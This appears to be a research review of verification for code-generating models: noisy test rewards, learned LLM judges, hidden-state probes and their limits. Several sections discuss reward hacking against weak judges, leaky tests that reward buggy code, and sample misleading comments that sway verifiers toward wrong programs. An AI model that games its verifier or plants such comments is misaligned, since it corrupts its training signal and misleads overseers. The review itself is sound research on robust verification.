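A mediocre verifier might be good enough if training tolerated many errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by deliberately corrupting test results. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, with 16 programs and three tests per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed. They always evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems, using the true test results.

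One experiment flipped test results in four patterns: single results, all results of one program, one test for all 16 programs, or the whole group at once. With whole-group flips, the final reward stayed within one point of clean training at noise rates up to 20% and was about two points lower at 30%. The best reward in each run fell by eight points at 40% noise and by 30 at 50%. The small losses are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

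It is easy to see why training survives this pattern. Flipping the whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 30% noise this is 0.4 × A, which is weaker but still points in the right direction.

A learned verifier makes a different kind of mistake, usually about one program and not about a whole group. The results at 10% noise suggest that such mistakes do more damage:

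| Source of the reward | Best reward on true tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.487 |
| True test results | 0.900 |
| Flips for the whole group | 0.891 |
| Flips of one test for all programs | 0.893 |
| Flips of all results for one program | 0.864 |
| Flips of single results | 0.854 |

Flipping all results of one program lowered performance by 3.6 points, four times as much as flipping whole groups. This result is based on only two training runs, and Plesner and colleagues tried the pattern only at this noise rate. The tolerance of 20% to 30% noise therefore doesn't show that training would tolerate a verifier that misjudges 20% to 30% of programs.

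### Errors that do not average out

Even flips of single programs are milder than a verifier's mistakes in one respect, because Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up in training. If the generator writes candidate C many times, random flips will sometimes reward it, but its average reward will still be lower than D's. A verifier that fails to detect the problem with rounding up will overrate C every time. Plesner and colleagues say that their random noise does not model such persistent errors.

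Learned verifiers came closer to replacing tests in another experiment, in which a language model read the program and the tests and predicted which tests would pass. The generator's best true reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the true reward declined after an early peak while the judge's reward kept rising. This pattern is typical of reward hacking but doesn't prove it, because the judge's reward was measured on the training problems and the true reward on others, and there was only one run per judge. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one mistook more failing results for passing ones.

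Tests also have persistent errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 agent trajectories used to train a software agent. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case the issue described.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such errors affect training. One group of models trained on the original MBPP tests, about three per problem, and the other on about 105 extra tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and roughly half of the programs they wrongly rewarded had real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the main model scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems when trained on the original tests than when trained on the extra tests, and the plausible loss was at most 0.75 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow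 during training. Zhang concludes that the models kept making mistakes they already made and did not learn to exploit the tests.

This is reassuring about small models with a few weak tests, but less so about learned verifiers. In controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Zhang summarises, systematic false positives led to results ranging from an early plateau to complete collapse, depending on which wrong answers earned a reward. A weak test suite limits which wrong programs can earn a reward. Even if it omits −5, a program still has to return the right answers for 6, 36 and 0. A learned verifier has no such minimum requirement, and may give a program a higher score just for its comments, length or familiar keywords. The 4-billion-parameter judge ran at a temperature of zero, so its errors on a given program and test should have been largely repeatable. The generator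 trained on its verdicts finished about 20 points below the one trained on real tests.

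## Do verifiers hold up against stronger generators, near-correct programs and disguised code?

A verifier trained on programs from one set of models will usually have to judge programs from newer ones. If its scores serve as a reward, the generator also changes during training. Versions of CodeRanker trained only on other models' programs hardly helped to choose among Codex's. Venkatkrishna and colleagues built the *Aletheia* testbed to measure the effects of such shifts one at a time, and to find out which parts of a compute-intensive training method help a verifier stay accurate under them.

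### How the testbed separates the shifts

Eight open models from 2023 and 2024 wrote the candidates. They form four pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same family, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Venkatkrishna's group sampled 50 solutions to each competition problem, in Python, C++ and Java, and ran them on about 25 tests. Each list has two to five candidates from a single model, only one of which is correct. The wrong solutions pass at most half of their tests in an easy list and 70% to 90% in a hard one.

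| Set | Generators | Tests passed by wrong programs | Lists | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | smaller | up to 50% | 50,000 | 1,247 |
| Familiar | smaller | up to 50% | 3,000 | 456 |
| Stronger generators | larger | up to 50% | 3,000 | 151 |
| Near-correct | smaller | 70–90% | 3,000 | 137 |
| Edited | smaller | up to 50%, with misleading comments added | 18,000 | 456 |

No problem appears in both training and evaluation. Each evaluation set has the same number of lists of each length, so random guessing succeeds (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 4 = 32.08% of the time.

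The verifiers started from versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each trained for 781 steps with 64 lists per step, about one pass through the data. The full method is GRPO with a reward for naming the right candidate, and the verifier can write up to 16,384 tokens before it answers.

### Near-correct programs do the most damage

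| Verifier | Familiar | Stronger generators | Near-correct | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 32.08% | 32.08% | 32.08% | 32.08% |
| 1.5B | 49.58% | 46.09% | 40.74% | 40.97% |
| 7B | 74.81% | 67.28% | 53.11% | 65.04% |
| 14B | 88.02% | 83.65% | 66.84% | 83.67% |

The 14B verifier lost only about four points on programs by stronger generators. This is encouraging, but the test is mild because the larger models belong to the same families as the smaller ones, and their wrong programs in this set still fail at least half of the tests. Stronger generators presumably also make subtler mistakes, and none of the sets tests both changes together. The result also depends on the starting model. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated the training with the 7B version of Olmo 3, a model from a different family, it scored 86.23% on familiar lists and 74.12% on those from stronger generators,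 a loss of 12 points.

The 14B verifier scored 21 points lower on near-correct programs, and some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a verifier checks a program by working through one input, and that its inputs resemble the real tests. A wrong program that passes 25% of the tests will fail on that input 75% of the time, but one that passes 80% will fail only 20% of the time. Even three inputs would expose the second program just 49% of the time. A verifier trained on easy lists can do well by tracing a typical example, but that isn't enough to catch a program that fails only in a corner case.

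The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because the sets use different problems. The published margin of ±0.7 points is also too narrow, because it treats the 3,000 near-correct lists as independent when they come from only 137 problems. Some of the "correct" programs may be near misses that the tests failed to catch, in which case no verifier could score 100%.

Top-1 accuracy ignores the order of the wrong programs. To measure the whole ranking, the verifier compares every pair of candidates, and the number of pairs each candidate wins gives its rank. Kendall's τ then compares this ranking with the order by tests passed:

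τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The version used in the testbed also corrects for ties. In the `next_perfect_square` example, D passes all four tests, B three, C two and A none. A verifier that ranks them D, C, B, A puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, even though it ranks the best program first.

The 14B verifier's τ was 0.60 both on familiar lists and with stronger generators, 0.57 on edited code and 0.31 on near-correct programs. Leaving ties aside, 0.60 means that about 80% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.31 means about 65%. Venkatkrishna's group treat τ as a guide to how well a verifier would work as a training reward, because GRPO uses the scores of all candidates. This is reasonable, but they did not train a generator with any of these verifiers.

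### Reasoning, wrong answers and fresh samples

The full method is expensive, so Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained verifiers without one of its three main ingredients.

The first is long reasoning. The verifiers without it started from ordinary Qwen2.5 models and wrote only a short analysis before giving a verdict.

The second is learning from the verifier's own wrong verdicts. The alternative, a version of the RAFT method, samples verdicts from the verifier, discards the wrong ones and trains it to imitate up to five of the right ones per list. With either method, every list contains wrong programs.

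The third is fresh samples, which are answers the verifier writes as it trains. The alternative was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of one right and one wrong answer that the starting models had written in advance.

The table lists the points lost with each omission, averaged over the four evaluation sets. The ranking columns give the loss in τ multiplied by 100.

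| Left out | Top-1, 1.5B | Top-1, 7B | Top-1, 14B | Ranking, 1.5B | Ranking, 7B | Ranking, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 9.0 | 15.0 | 26.3 | 11.3 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| Wrong answers | 12.1 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Fresh samples | 23.3 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 12.4 | 10.5 |

Long reasoning helps larger verifiers more. Raising only the limit on reasoning length, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, lifted the 14B verifier's average from 62.69% to 80.54%, but the 1.5B verifier's only from 37.76% to 44.38%. The first row shows the same pattern, but it mixes the effect of reasoning with that of a different starting model.

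The paper's other main conclusion, that fresh samples become less important as verifiers grow, is less secure. The 1.5B verifier trained on stored answers scored 21.11%, worse than guessing, mainly because it often wrote on and on without reaching a verdict. Only 43% of its answers ended in a valid choice, and top-1 accuracy counts the rest as wrong. Dividing accuracy by the share of valid answers gives a rough idea of how well each verifier judged when it did reach a verdict:

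| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45% | 70% | 84% |
| Without wrong answers | 44% | 62% | 69% |
| Without fresh samples | 49% | 59% | 74% |

These figures overstate the performance of a verifier that fails to finish the hardest lists, so the 49% does not show that stored answers are better at the smallest size. But they suggest that fresh samples mainly helped the 1.5B verifier to finish. At 7B and 14B, fresh samples improved judgement by about the same amount. Wrong answers seem to matter more as the verifier grows, a trend hidden by the nearly constant losses in top-1 accuracy. The ranking measure, which skips comparisons without a valid verdict, fits this reading better than the headline claims do. On that measure, leaving out fresh samples causes the smallest loss at 1.5B.

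Larger verifiers also trained less steadily when trained without wrong answers. The 14B verifier's reward stopped rising and even fell during training. One cause is that easy lists supply most of the right answers, so the verifier keeps training on what it can already do. Its average was 51.20% when it imitated every right answer, compared with 67.20% when it imitated at most five per list.

### What each method costs

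Venkatkrishna's group report the cost of one training step, assuming a price of $10.60 per hour for each GPU. Multiplying by 781 steps gives the approximate cost of each 14B run:

| Training | Cost | Average top-1 | Near-correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | $28,900 | 80.54% | 66.84% |
| Without fresh samples | $5,500 | 73.89% | 67.58% |
| Without wrong answers | $10,100 | 67.20% | 65.23% |
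| Without long reasoning | $7,400 | 54.26% | 44.15% |

Training on stored answers looks like the best value, at less than a fifth of the full price. A compromise, in which the verifier writes a large batch of answers and then takes four training steps on it, saved little. It cost about $24,300 and reached 75.29%. A cheaper option for small budgets is a 7B verifier without long reasoning, which cost about $1,600 and reached 50.07%.

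On near-correct programs, the first three methods in the table are practically tied, and only the verifier without long reasoning is far behind. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that reasoning is what lets a verifier handle hard comparisons as well as easy ones. But reasoning alone can't be enough, because another 14B verifier that reasoned at length scored only 48.53% on the near-correct lists. It was trained only to imitate stored right answers, without wrong answers or fresh samples. Reasoning apparently has to be combined with training on wrong answers, fresh samples, or both.

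The dollar figures leave out the cost of generating thousands of tokens per judgement, which may well exceed the cost of running the tests for short competition programs. Taking a vote over several of a verifier's answers adds to this cost for a small gain in accuracy. With eight votes, one 7B verifier's accuracy on pairs of programs rose from 80.0% to 83.0%.

### Comments that change the verdict

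The edited lists test whether a verifier believes what a program's comments claim. Applied to `next_perfect_square`, one of the edits could give the wrong candidate C a false origin:

```
# Official reference solution from the contest website
def next_perfect_square(n):
    if n < 0:
        return 0
    return math.ceil(math.sqrt(n)) ** 2
```

Another could accuse the correct candidate D of a bug it doesn't have:

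```
def next_perfect_square(n):
    if n < 0:
        return 0
    # Bug: skips a square when n is already a perfect square
    return (math.isqrt(n) + 1) ** 2
```

Neither comment affects what the program does, but a language model processes comments and code as one text, and in most of its training code, comments are roughly true. The second comment is specific enough to sound like the result of careful checking. To reject that comment, a verifier has to try a perfect square such as 36, find that the function returns 49, and take into account that the task asks for the next square, not the nearest one.

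Venkatkrishna and colleagues chose six edits by trying twelve on untrained reasoning models and counting the verdicts that changed. If an edit is harmless, about half of the changed verdicts should move towards the wrong program. The share was 76% for a comment that called the correct program incorrect, 73% for a false claim to be the reference solution, 72% for a comment that called a wrong program correct, and 71% for comments describing an imaginary error. The other two edits describe the author as an experienced or a junior developer. All six are claims in words, so the edited set does not test verifiers on disguised code.

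The full 14B verifier largely ignored these claims, but the other 14B verifiers did not:

| 14B verifier | Familiar | Edited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, up to 16,384 tokens | 88.02% | 83.67% | 4.4 |
| Full method, up to 8,192 tokens | 78.37% | 65.71% | 12.7 |
| Full method, up to 4,096 tokens | 73.23% | 58.09% | 15.1 |
| Without long reasoning | 63.45% | 54.24% | 9.2 |
| Without wrong answers | 75.55% | 62.03% | 13.5 |
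| Without fresh samples | 82.56% | 71.06% | 11.5 |

Reasoning under a tight limit made the verifier easier to mislead than a short analysis did. Perhaps the limit left enough room to consider the claim in the comment but not to check it. Using the verifier trained on stored answers saves compute, but that saving looks less worthwhile if someone, or a generator in training, has an incentive to mislead it.

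Training small verifiers on such edits helped very little. The researchers trained 1.5B verifiers on a mixture of all four kinds of list, with comments added at random to right and wrong programs. On edited code, the verifier trained without wrong answers rose from 29.12% to 29.67%, and the one trained on stored answers rose from 19.37% to 20.08%. The researchers did not try this with larger verifiers, which might have learned more.

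Several of the edits come from earlier work on general language models. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked six models with no special training as verifiers whether human-written solutions to 200 beginner problems in each of five programming languages were correct. The table shows how two of the models did on Python.

| Edit | GPT-4o, correct programs accepted | GPT-4o, wrong programs rejected | Llama 3.1 70B, correct programs accepted | Llama 3.1 70B, wrong programs rejected |
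|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 49.0% | 83.5% |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 83.3% | 58.1% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 24.5% | 93.0% |
| Variables renamed to random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% | 50.0% | 81.9% |

For GPT-4o, the average of the two columns stays between 71% and 74% under every edit. The comments changed how readily it accepted programs much more than how well it told correct programs from incorrect ones. Llama's average improved with the comment "correct code", because it had been rejecting half of the correct programs. The ranking might therefore suffer little if every candidate carried the same comment. A comment that appears on only some candidates is more dangerous, because a generator trained on such scores could learn to add it.

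Moon and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging. This roughly halved the average effect of the edits on wrong programs, but accuracy on unedited code fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Prompting a model to be careful seems to work less well than rewarding it for correct judgments.

### Renamed variables, dead code and shuffled functions

Evidence on changes to the code itself is more indirect. Venkatkrishna et al. cite two papers for the claim that models that predict execution are brittle to rewrites that preserve a program's behavior, but neither paper tested a trained verifier.

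Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, planted simple bugs in 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked ten models which line was faulty. When a model found the bug, they edited the program and asked again. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a loop that stopped one row too early in a program that places queens on a chessboard. The researchers then renamed the main function `howManyQueens` and the board `final_result`, and added a comment that the function counts queens. After these changes, the model picked a harmless line elsewhere.

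Across all edits, the models failed to find 78% of the bugs they had found before. On average, they still found 29.0% after misleading renaming, 25.6% after misleading comments and 20.4% after code that never runs was inserted. They found fewer bugs as the number of edits increased. In Python, the share found fell from 42.9% with one edit to 29.3% with eight.

The 78% probably overstates the effect of the edits. Haroon and colleagues kept only the bugs that a model had found once, and several models found fewer than one in five to begin with. Some of those first successes must have been lucky, so the models would sometimes have failed a second try on the unchanged program too, but the published results include no such repeat. The answer also had to match the exact line number, which extra code and reordered functions shift, so a model could recognise the bug and still give the wrong line.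 The decline with more edits is better evidence that the edits themselves do harm, although extra comments and dead code also make a program longer.

The second paper, *SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025), has less to do with disguised code. It tested how well 21 models could predict the output of programs, with all comments removed so that they would not leak the answers. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score rose from 51.6 to 59.5 out of 100. Accuracy fell as programs took longer to run, and even the best models got almost nothing right on computations of more than a second. This limits what a verifier can do by tracing a program's execution, whether or not the code is disguised.

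Renaming seems to do less harm than misleading words. In the screening by Venkatkrishna and colleagues, 56% of the verdicts that changed after renaming switched to favour the wrong program, close to the 50% expected by chance. For code shortened to as few characters as possible, the figure was 51%. They dropped both edits as a result, so their trained verifiers were never tried on them. In Moon's experiments, renaming shifted accuracy by 4.3 points on average, while comments about the wrong task shifted it by 15.3.

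Newer work also finds that renaming has no consistent effect on confidence. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that adversarial renaming lowered models' confidence in their wrong answers on 26 of 50 tasks and raised it on 24. For the 1.5B reasoning model on which Venkatkrishna's smallest verifier was built, confidence rose on 30 of 49 tasks. Renaming may therefore add noise to a verifier's scores without reliably favouring wrong programs. A generator could not easily exploit this noise, but it would still cause the verifier to make some wrong choices. Coding agents are also sensitive to changes like renaming. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that the ranking of models by robustness can change when the same models run inside a different agent.

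### From the testbed to ordinary selection

To test whether the results carry over, Venkatkrishna and colleagues had a 7B generator write 16 solutions to each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and let each of 21 verifiers choose one. Random choice solved 15.63% of the problems, and a perfect verifier, which picks a correct solution whenever there is one, would solve 26.16%. The best 14B verifier solved 24.83%, or 87% of the possible gain over random choice. The 14B verifier trained on stored answers solved 23.79%, and the one without long reasoning solved 18.58%.

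The result is impressive, but picking a correct solution was easier than in the testbed. On the roughly 276 problems with any correct solution, about 60% of the solutions were correct on average. A random pick would therefore succeed about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the verifier.

The best and worst of the 21 verifiers were only about eight points apart, and many of the differences could be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant in 37 comparisons. The testbed's ranking measure had predicted the better verifier in all 37, and its top-1 accuracy had done so in 35. Two existing benchmarks for reward models, RM-Bench and Themis-CodeRewardBench, had predicted the better verifier in 34 and 29, respectively.

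The full method's lead depends on the benchmark. On the code problems of RM-Bench, where guessing scores 50%, the full 14B verifier reached 80.80% and the one trained on stored answers 71.10%. On Themis-CodeRewardBench, which covers other coding tasks and more criteria than correctness, the full verifier scored slightly lower, 85.27% against 85.79%. The extra $23,000 of training seems to improve the judging of competition programs more than the judging of code in general. All these comparisons use a single training run per verifier.

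### When no candidate is right

The testbed's prompt states that exactly one candidate is correct, which makes the task easier because the verifier can find the answer by eliminating the others. With two candidates, spotting one obvious failure is enough. The verifier also never has to judge whether a program is good enough to use. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, 74% of the problems had no correct solution among the 16, and a verifier that always picks one gives the user no warning of this.

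Models often judge a program badly when they see it on its own. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed correct and buggy versions of hardware designs in the language Verilog. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A model that rejects half of all correct programs might still do well at picking the correct program from a list known to contain one, since it only has to rank that program above the others.

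Lyu and colleagues found the same tendency in models checking mathematical proofs written in the formal language Lean. Half of the proofs were valid, but the stronger models often reported errors in valid ones and scored below weaker models that tended to accept everything. Asking for more explanation could make this worse, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code even more. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) likewise describes verdicts on code as sensitive to the prompt, the task format and the choice of model. Training with execution results could correct these tendencies, but only if the training data include lists of programs in which none, or several, are correct.

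Every problem in the testbed is a self-contained competition task. Venkatkrishna's group acknowledge that a verifier would be most useful where code is hard to run, which is also where a testbed like theirs is hardest to build. Their generators are far weaker than those of late 2026, which would probably solve most of the same problems. The wrong programs that newer generators still produce are likely to resemble those in the near-correct lists, where the best 14B verifiers chose a wrong program about a third of the time.

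## Does a generator's own hidden state reveal whether its code is correct?

The best verifiers in the *Aletheia* testbed write thousands of tokens of reasoning before each verdict. The generator has already computed a hidden state for every token at every layer while writing the program. If those states reveal whether the program is correct, a verdict requires little extra computation. CodeRL also used hidden states, but they came from a separate critic trained to judge programs. Since 2025, several groups have instead left the generator unchanged and trained only a small classifier, called a probe, on its states. These probes predict success well above chance, but they often detect how hard the problem is rather than which of several candidates is correct.

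### From a hidden state to a prediction

The labels for a probe come from running programs on tests, as they did for CodeRanker. Researchers also have to choose which hidden state to use, since a 36-layer model produces 7,200 of them for a 200-token program, one for each token at each layer. They usually choose the program's last token, because its state can draw on the problem and all of the code. The best layer varies between models. The first layers tend to do worst, and the final layer often does slightly worse than the layers just before it, perhaps because it is specialised for predicting the next token.

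A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the chosen state h by a learned weight, adds the results and an offset b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Suppose a state has only three coordinates, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), the weights are (0.8, 0.5, 0.6) and the offset is −0.4. The sum is 0.4 − 0.6 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the predicted probability of passing is 0.65.

A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of the failing programs from that of the passing ones. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new program's score is how far its state lies along that direction.

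Splitting the data by problem matters even more for a probe than for CodeRanker, because every candidate's state also reflects the prompt. The layer also has to be chosen without using the test set, since the best of 36 layers will score well partly by luck.

Outsiders can build such probes only for models whose weights are public. Even then, they usually have to run the finished text through the model again, because fast generation software doesn't expose hidden states.

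### Openia

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to predict correctness from hidden states with Openia, described in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*. They generated ten programs per problem using each of five open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Their probe takes the last layer's hidden state at the last token as input. It has two small hidden layers, so it isn't strictly linear.

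When training and test problems came from the same benchmark, the probe was right about 73% to 79% of the time. Classifiers that used CodeBERT or the similar CodeT5+ to encode the finished code were right 64% to 75% of the time. In a harder test, the probe was trained on MBPP and applied to HumanEval. The second column below, calculated from the published counts, shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer for that generator.

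| Generator | Always the commoner answer | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | Openia | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53% | 50% | 47% | 66% | 93% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79% | 35% | 66% | 65% | 94% |
| Code Llama 7B | 61% | 58% | 63% | 69% | 97% |
| Code Llama 13B | 59% | 61% | 62% | 64% | 95% |
| Magicoder 7B | 73% | 46% | 54% | 56% | 94% |

For two of the five generators, the probe did worse than always giving the same answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did far better with no training on the task, but it may have seen HumanEval's solutions, since the benchmark is old and public.

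Bui and colleagues also report that on DevEval, a benchmark of functions from real projects, the probe improved on a small generator judging its own code by up to three times. The probe's accuracy was 75% to 86%, but always answering "incorrect" would have done about as well, because between 75% and 88% of the programs were wrong, depending on the generator.

On Code Llama 7B's HumanEval programs, the probe recognised programs with wrong output (F1 of 0.82) nearly as well as programs with undefined names (0.86), whereas CodeRanker was much better at predicting crashes than wrong output. Perhaps the generator's states contain information about wrong output that CodeBERT can't extract from the text. But a probe that only recognises hard problems would also flag every kind of failure about equally.

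### Predicting success before any code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe on only the generator's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The generator, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, made one attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench problems and solved 40% of them.

With 2,560 coordinates and only 444 examples, a probe could easily memorise its training data, so Di Cicco compressed the states to the main directions in which they vary and penalised large weights. Di Cicco chose the layer and the penalty strength using only the training problems. The probe's AUROC on held-out problems averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits.

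Prompt length might explain such a result, since long problem statements may describe harder problems. A model that knew only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657, and more flexible models did no better with the same number. Di Cicco then removed length from the hidden states. For each coordinate j, a straight line fitted to the training problems predicts the value from the length, and the probe receives only the remainder:

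h_j − (a_j + c_j × length)

If a coordinate is 3.0 and the line predicts 2.6 for a prompt of that length, the probe receives the difference, 0.4. The AUROC fell only to 0.842, so most of the signal is not a linear effect of prompt length.

Other properties of the problems could still account for much of the probe's performance. A baseline using LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard labels would show how much the probe adds to an ordinary difficulty rating. The generator was also limited to 1,024 new tokens per attempt, so the probe may partly have learned which problems need long answers. The published margin of ±0.008 covers the variation between splits of the same 444 problems, but not the uncertainty from using so few problems or a single model.

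With a prediction this early, a system could draw more samples for a problem that looks hard, or send it straight to a stronger model. Retrying was less promising. Given up to four repairs, this generator solved only 20 of the 266 problems it had failed on its first attempt.

But this state cannot help to choose among candidate programs for the same prompt. It depends only on the prompt, so every candidate would get the same score.

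### Hard problems and wrong candidates

An AUROC computed over many problems at once can hide this limitation. Suppose a generator writes five candidates for an easy problem and four are correct, then writes five for a hard problem and one is correct. The table compares two ways of scoring these ten candidates.

| Scores on the easy problem | Scores on the hard problem | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
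|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every candidate | 0.2 for every candidate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 if correct, 0.1 if wrong | 0.9 if correct, 0.7 if wrong | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Pooled AUROC compares each of the five correct candidates with each of the five wrong ones, for 25 pairs in total. In the first row, the correct candidate scores higher in the 16 pairs that match a correct candidate from an easy problem with a wrong one from a hard problem. In eight other pairs, both candidates come from the same problem and have tied scores, so each pair counts as half. In the last pair, the wrong candidate scores higher. The AUROC is therefore (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80, even though the scores don't help choose between candidates for the same problem.

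Within-problem AUROC uses only the eight pairs in which both programs come from the same problem. The scores in the second row rank all eight correctly, so picking the highest-scoring program for each problem would always give a correct one. Their pooled AUROC is still worse than guessing because the scores for the hard problem's programs are too high.

A high pooled AUROC is useful for deciding which problems need human review or a full test run, but best-of-n selection and GRPO training need a high within-problem AUROC.

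### More tokens, single lines and whole agent runs

The last token's hidden state may not be the best place to look for a mistake made in the middle of a program. Klassert (2026) tested this in the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, using four newer models and ten programs per problem. The table gives pooled AUROC on LiveCodeBench for probes that read a single token's state.

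| Token | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-20b | Nemotron 3 Nano | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the response | 0.863 | 0.780 | 0.798 | 0.817 |
| First token of the code | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.843 |
| Last token of the code | 0.903 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.854 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the probes predict correctness nearly as well at the first token as they do later. For gpt-oss, which reasons before it writes code, the AUROC rises during the reasoning and hardly changes while the model writes the program. Both patterns suggest that the probes mainly detect whether the model has found a way to solve the problem, and much less whether it then made a mistake in writing the code.

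Klassert also trained a recurrent network, which reads the states of all code tokens in order. On LiveCodeBench, it did worse for all four models than using the state of the best single token. Keeping only the state at the end of each line improved results for three of the four models on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks that call libraries, but by less than 0.03. Keeping only the tokens where Qwen3-Coder's uncertainty was lowest worked better than keeping only those where it was highest.

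The best F1 reported in the thesis is 0.96, for Nemotron on LiveCodeBench. About 87% of Nemotron's programs there were correct, so a probe that always answered "correct" would get an F1 of about 0.93. The probes were much weaker on BigCodeBench, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73 in the standard prompt format.

Training a probe to find the faulty line requires labels for individual lines. Klassert gave each wrong program to another model, which tried up to four times to repair it with as few changes as possible. If a repair passed the tests, Klassert labeled the lines it changed as faulty. In a manual check of 100 samples, almost 90% of these labels matched the actual bug. Unlike CodeRL's critic, this probe trains on labels for single tokens.

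| Known-wrong programs from | Faulty line ranked first: probe | Random | Faulty line in top three: probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 38% | 81% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49% | 19% | 71% | 38% |

Random ranking does so well because the repairs often rewrote much of the program. In the Qwen3-Coder data, 42% of lines counted as faulty. The probe still adds information, and problem difficulty can't explain this because each comparison is made within a single program. When the data also included correct programs, the best F1 for finding faulty lines was only about 0.3. The method is therefore better suited to showing a programmer where to look after a test has failed than to detecting that a program is wrong.

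Coding agents pose a different problem because the program keeps changing. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 runs by two models on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They tested the project after every edit and trained probes to predict the result from the agent's current hidden state. In predicting whether the project passed all its tests, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. When they applied a probe trained on one benchmark to the other, its AUROC usually fell by 0.04 to 0.09.

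Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict test results a given number of steps ahead. For Laguna, the AUROC fell from 0.77 for the current program to about 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.82 to about 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. They conclude that the agent's states represent programs it has not yet written.

The probe's apparent foresight may have simpler explanations. A label doesn't change until the next edit, and the median run has 52 steps but only two edits, so the program is often the same 25 steps later. A probe that detects hard tasks would also predict failure at any distance, which could explain why the AUROC on SWE-bench Pro levels off at about 0.60 even 50 steps ahead. Retraining on shuffled labels gave an AUROC of 0.50, but this only rules out a probe that fits noise. A stronger test of foresight would compare steps within the same task, just before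 an edit that changes the test result.

### Confidence and steering in diffusion models

A probe is worth building only if it does better than the generator's own token probabilities, which need no extra training. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison mainly for diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. Parts of a program are therefore visible while much of the rest can still change.

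The researchers built their probe from the difference between the average hidden states for correct and incorrect programs, and compared only programs for the same problem. Across six diffusion models, the best within-problem AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. The probe also responded to small edits, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. For one model, DiffuCoder, it ranked the working version above the broken one in 67% to 69% of pairs, so it wasn't relying on style alone.

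The models' own confidence predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. In a separate experiment with DiffuCoder, the probe reached 0.842, and two confidence measures reached 0.838 and 0.798. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary generator that writes from left to right, the probe reached 0.677 and the average token log-probability reached 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 95 programs for 19 problems. Miglani and colleagues also picked the best layer using the test scores, which favours the probe.

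They then tried to improve DiffuCoder's programs by steering, which meant adding a multiple of the direction to the model's hidden states during generation. This should have pushed the hidden states towards those of passing programs.

| Change to the hidden states | Tasks solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Towards passing programs | 14 |
| Towards passing programs, blank positions only | 15 |
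| Towards failing programs | 5 |
| Random direction | 15 |
| Direction trained to make reference solutions more likely | 5 |

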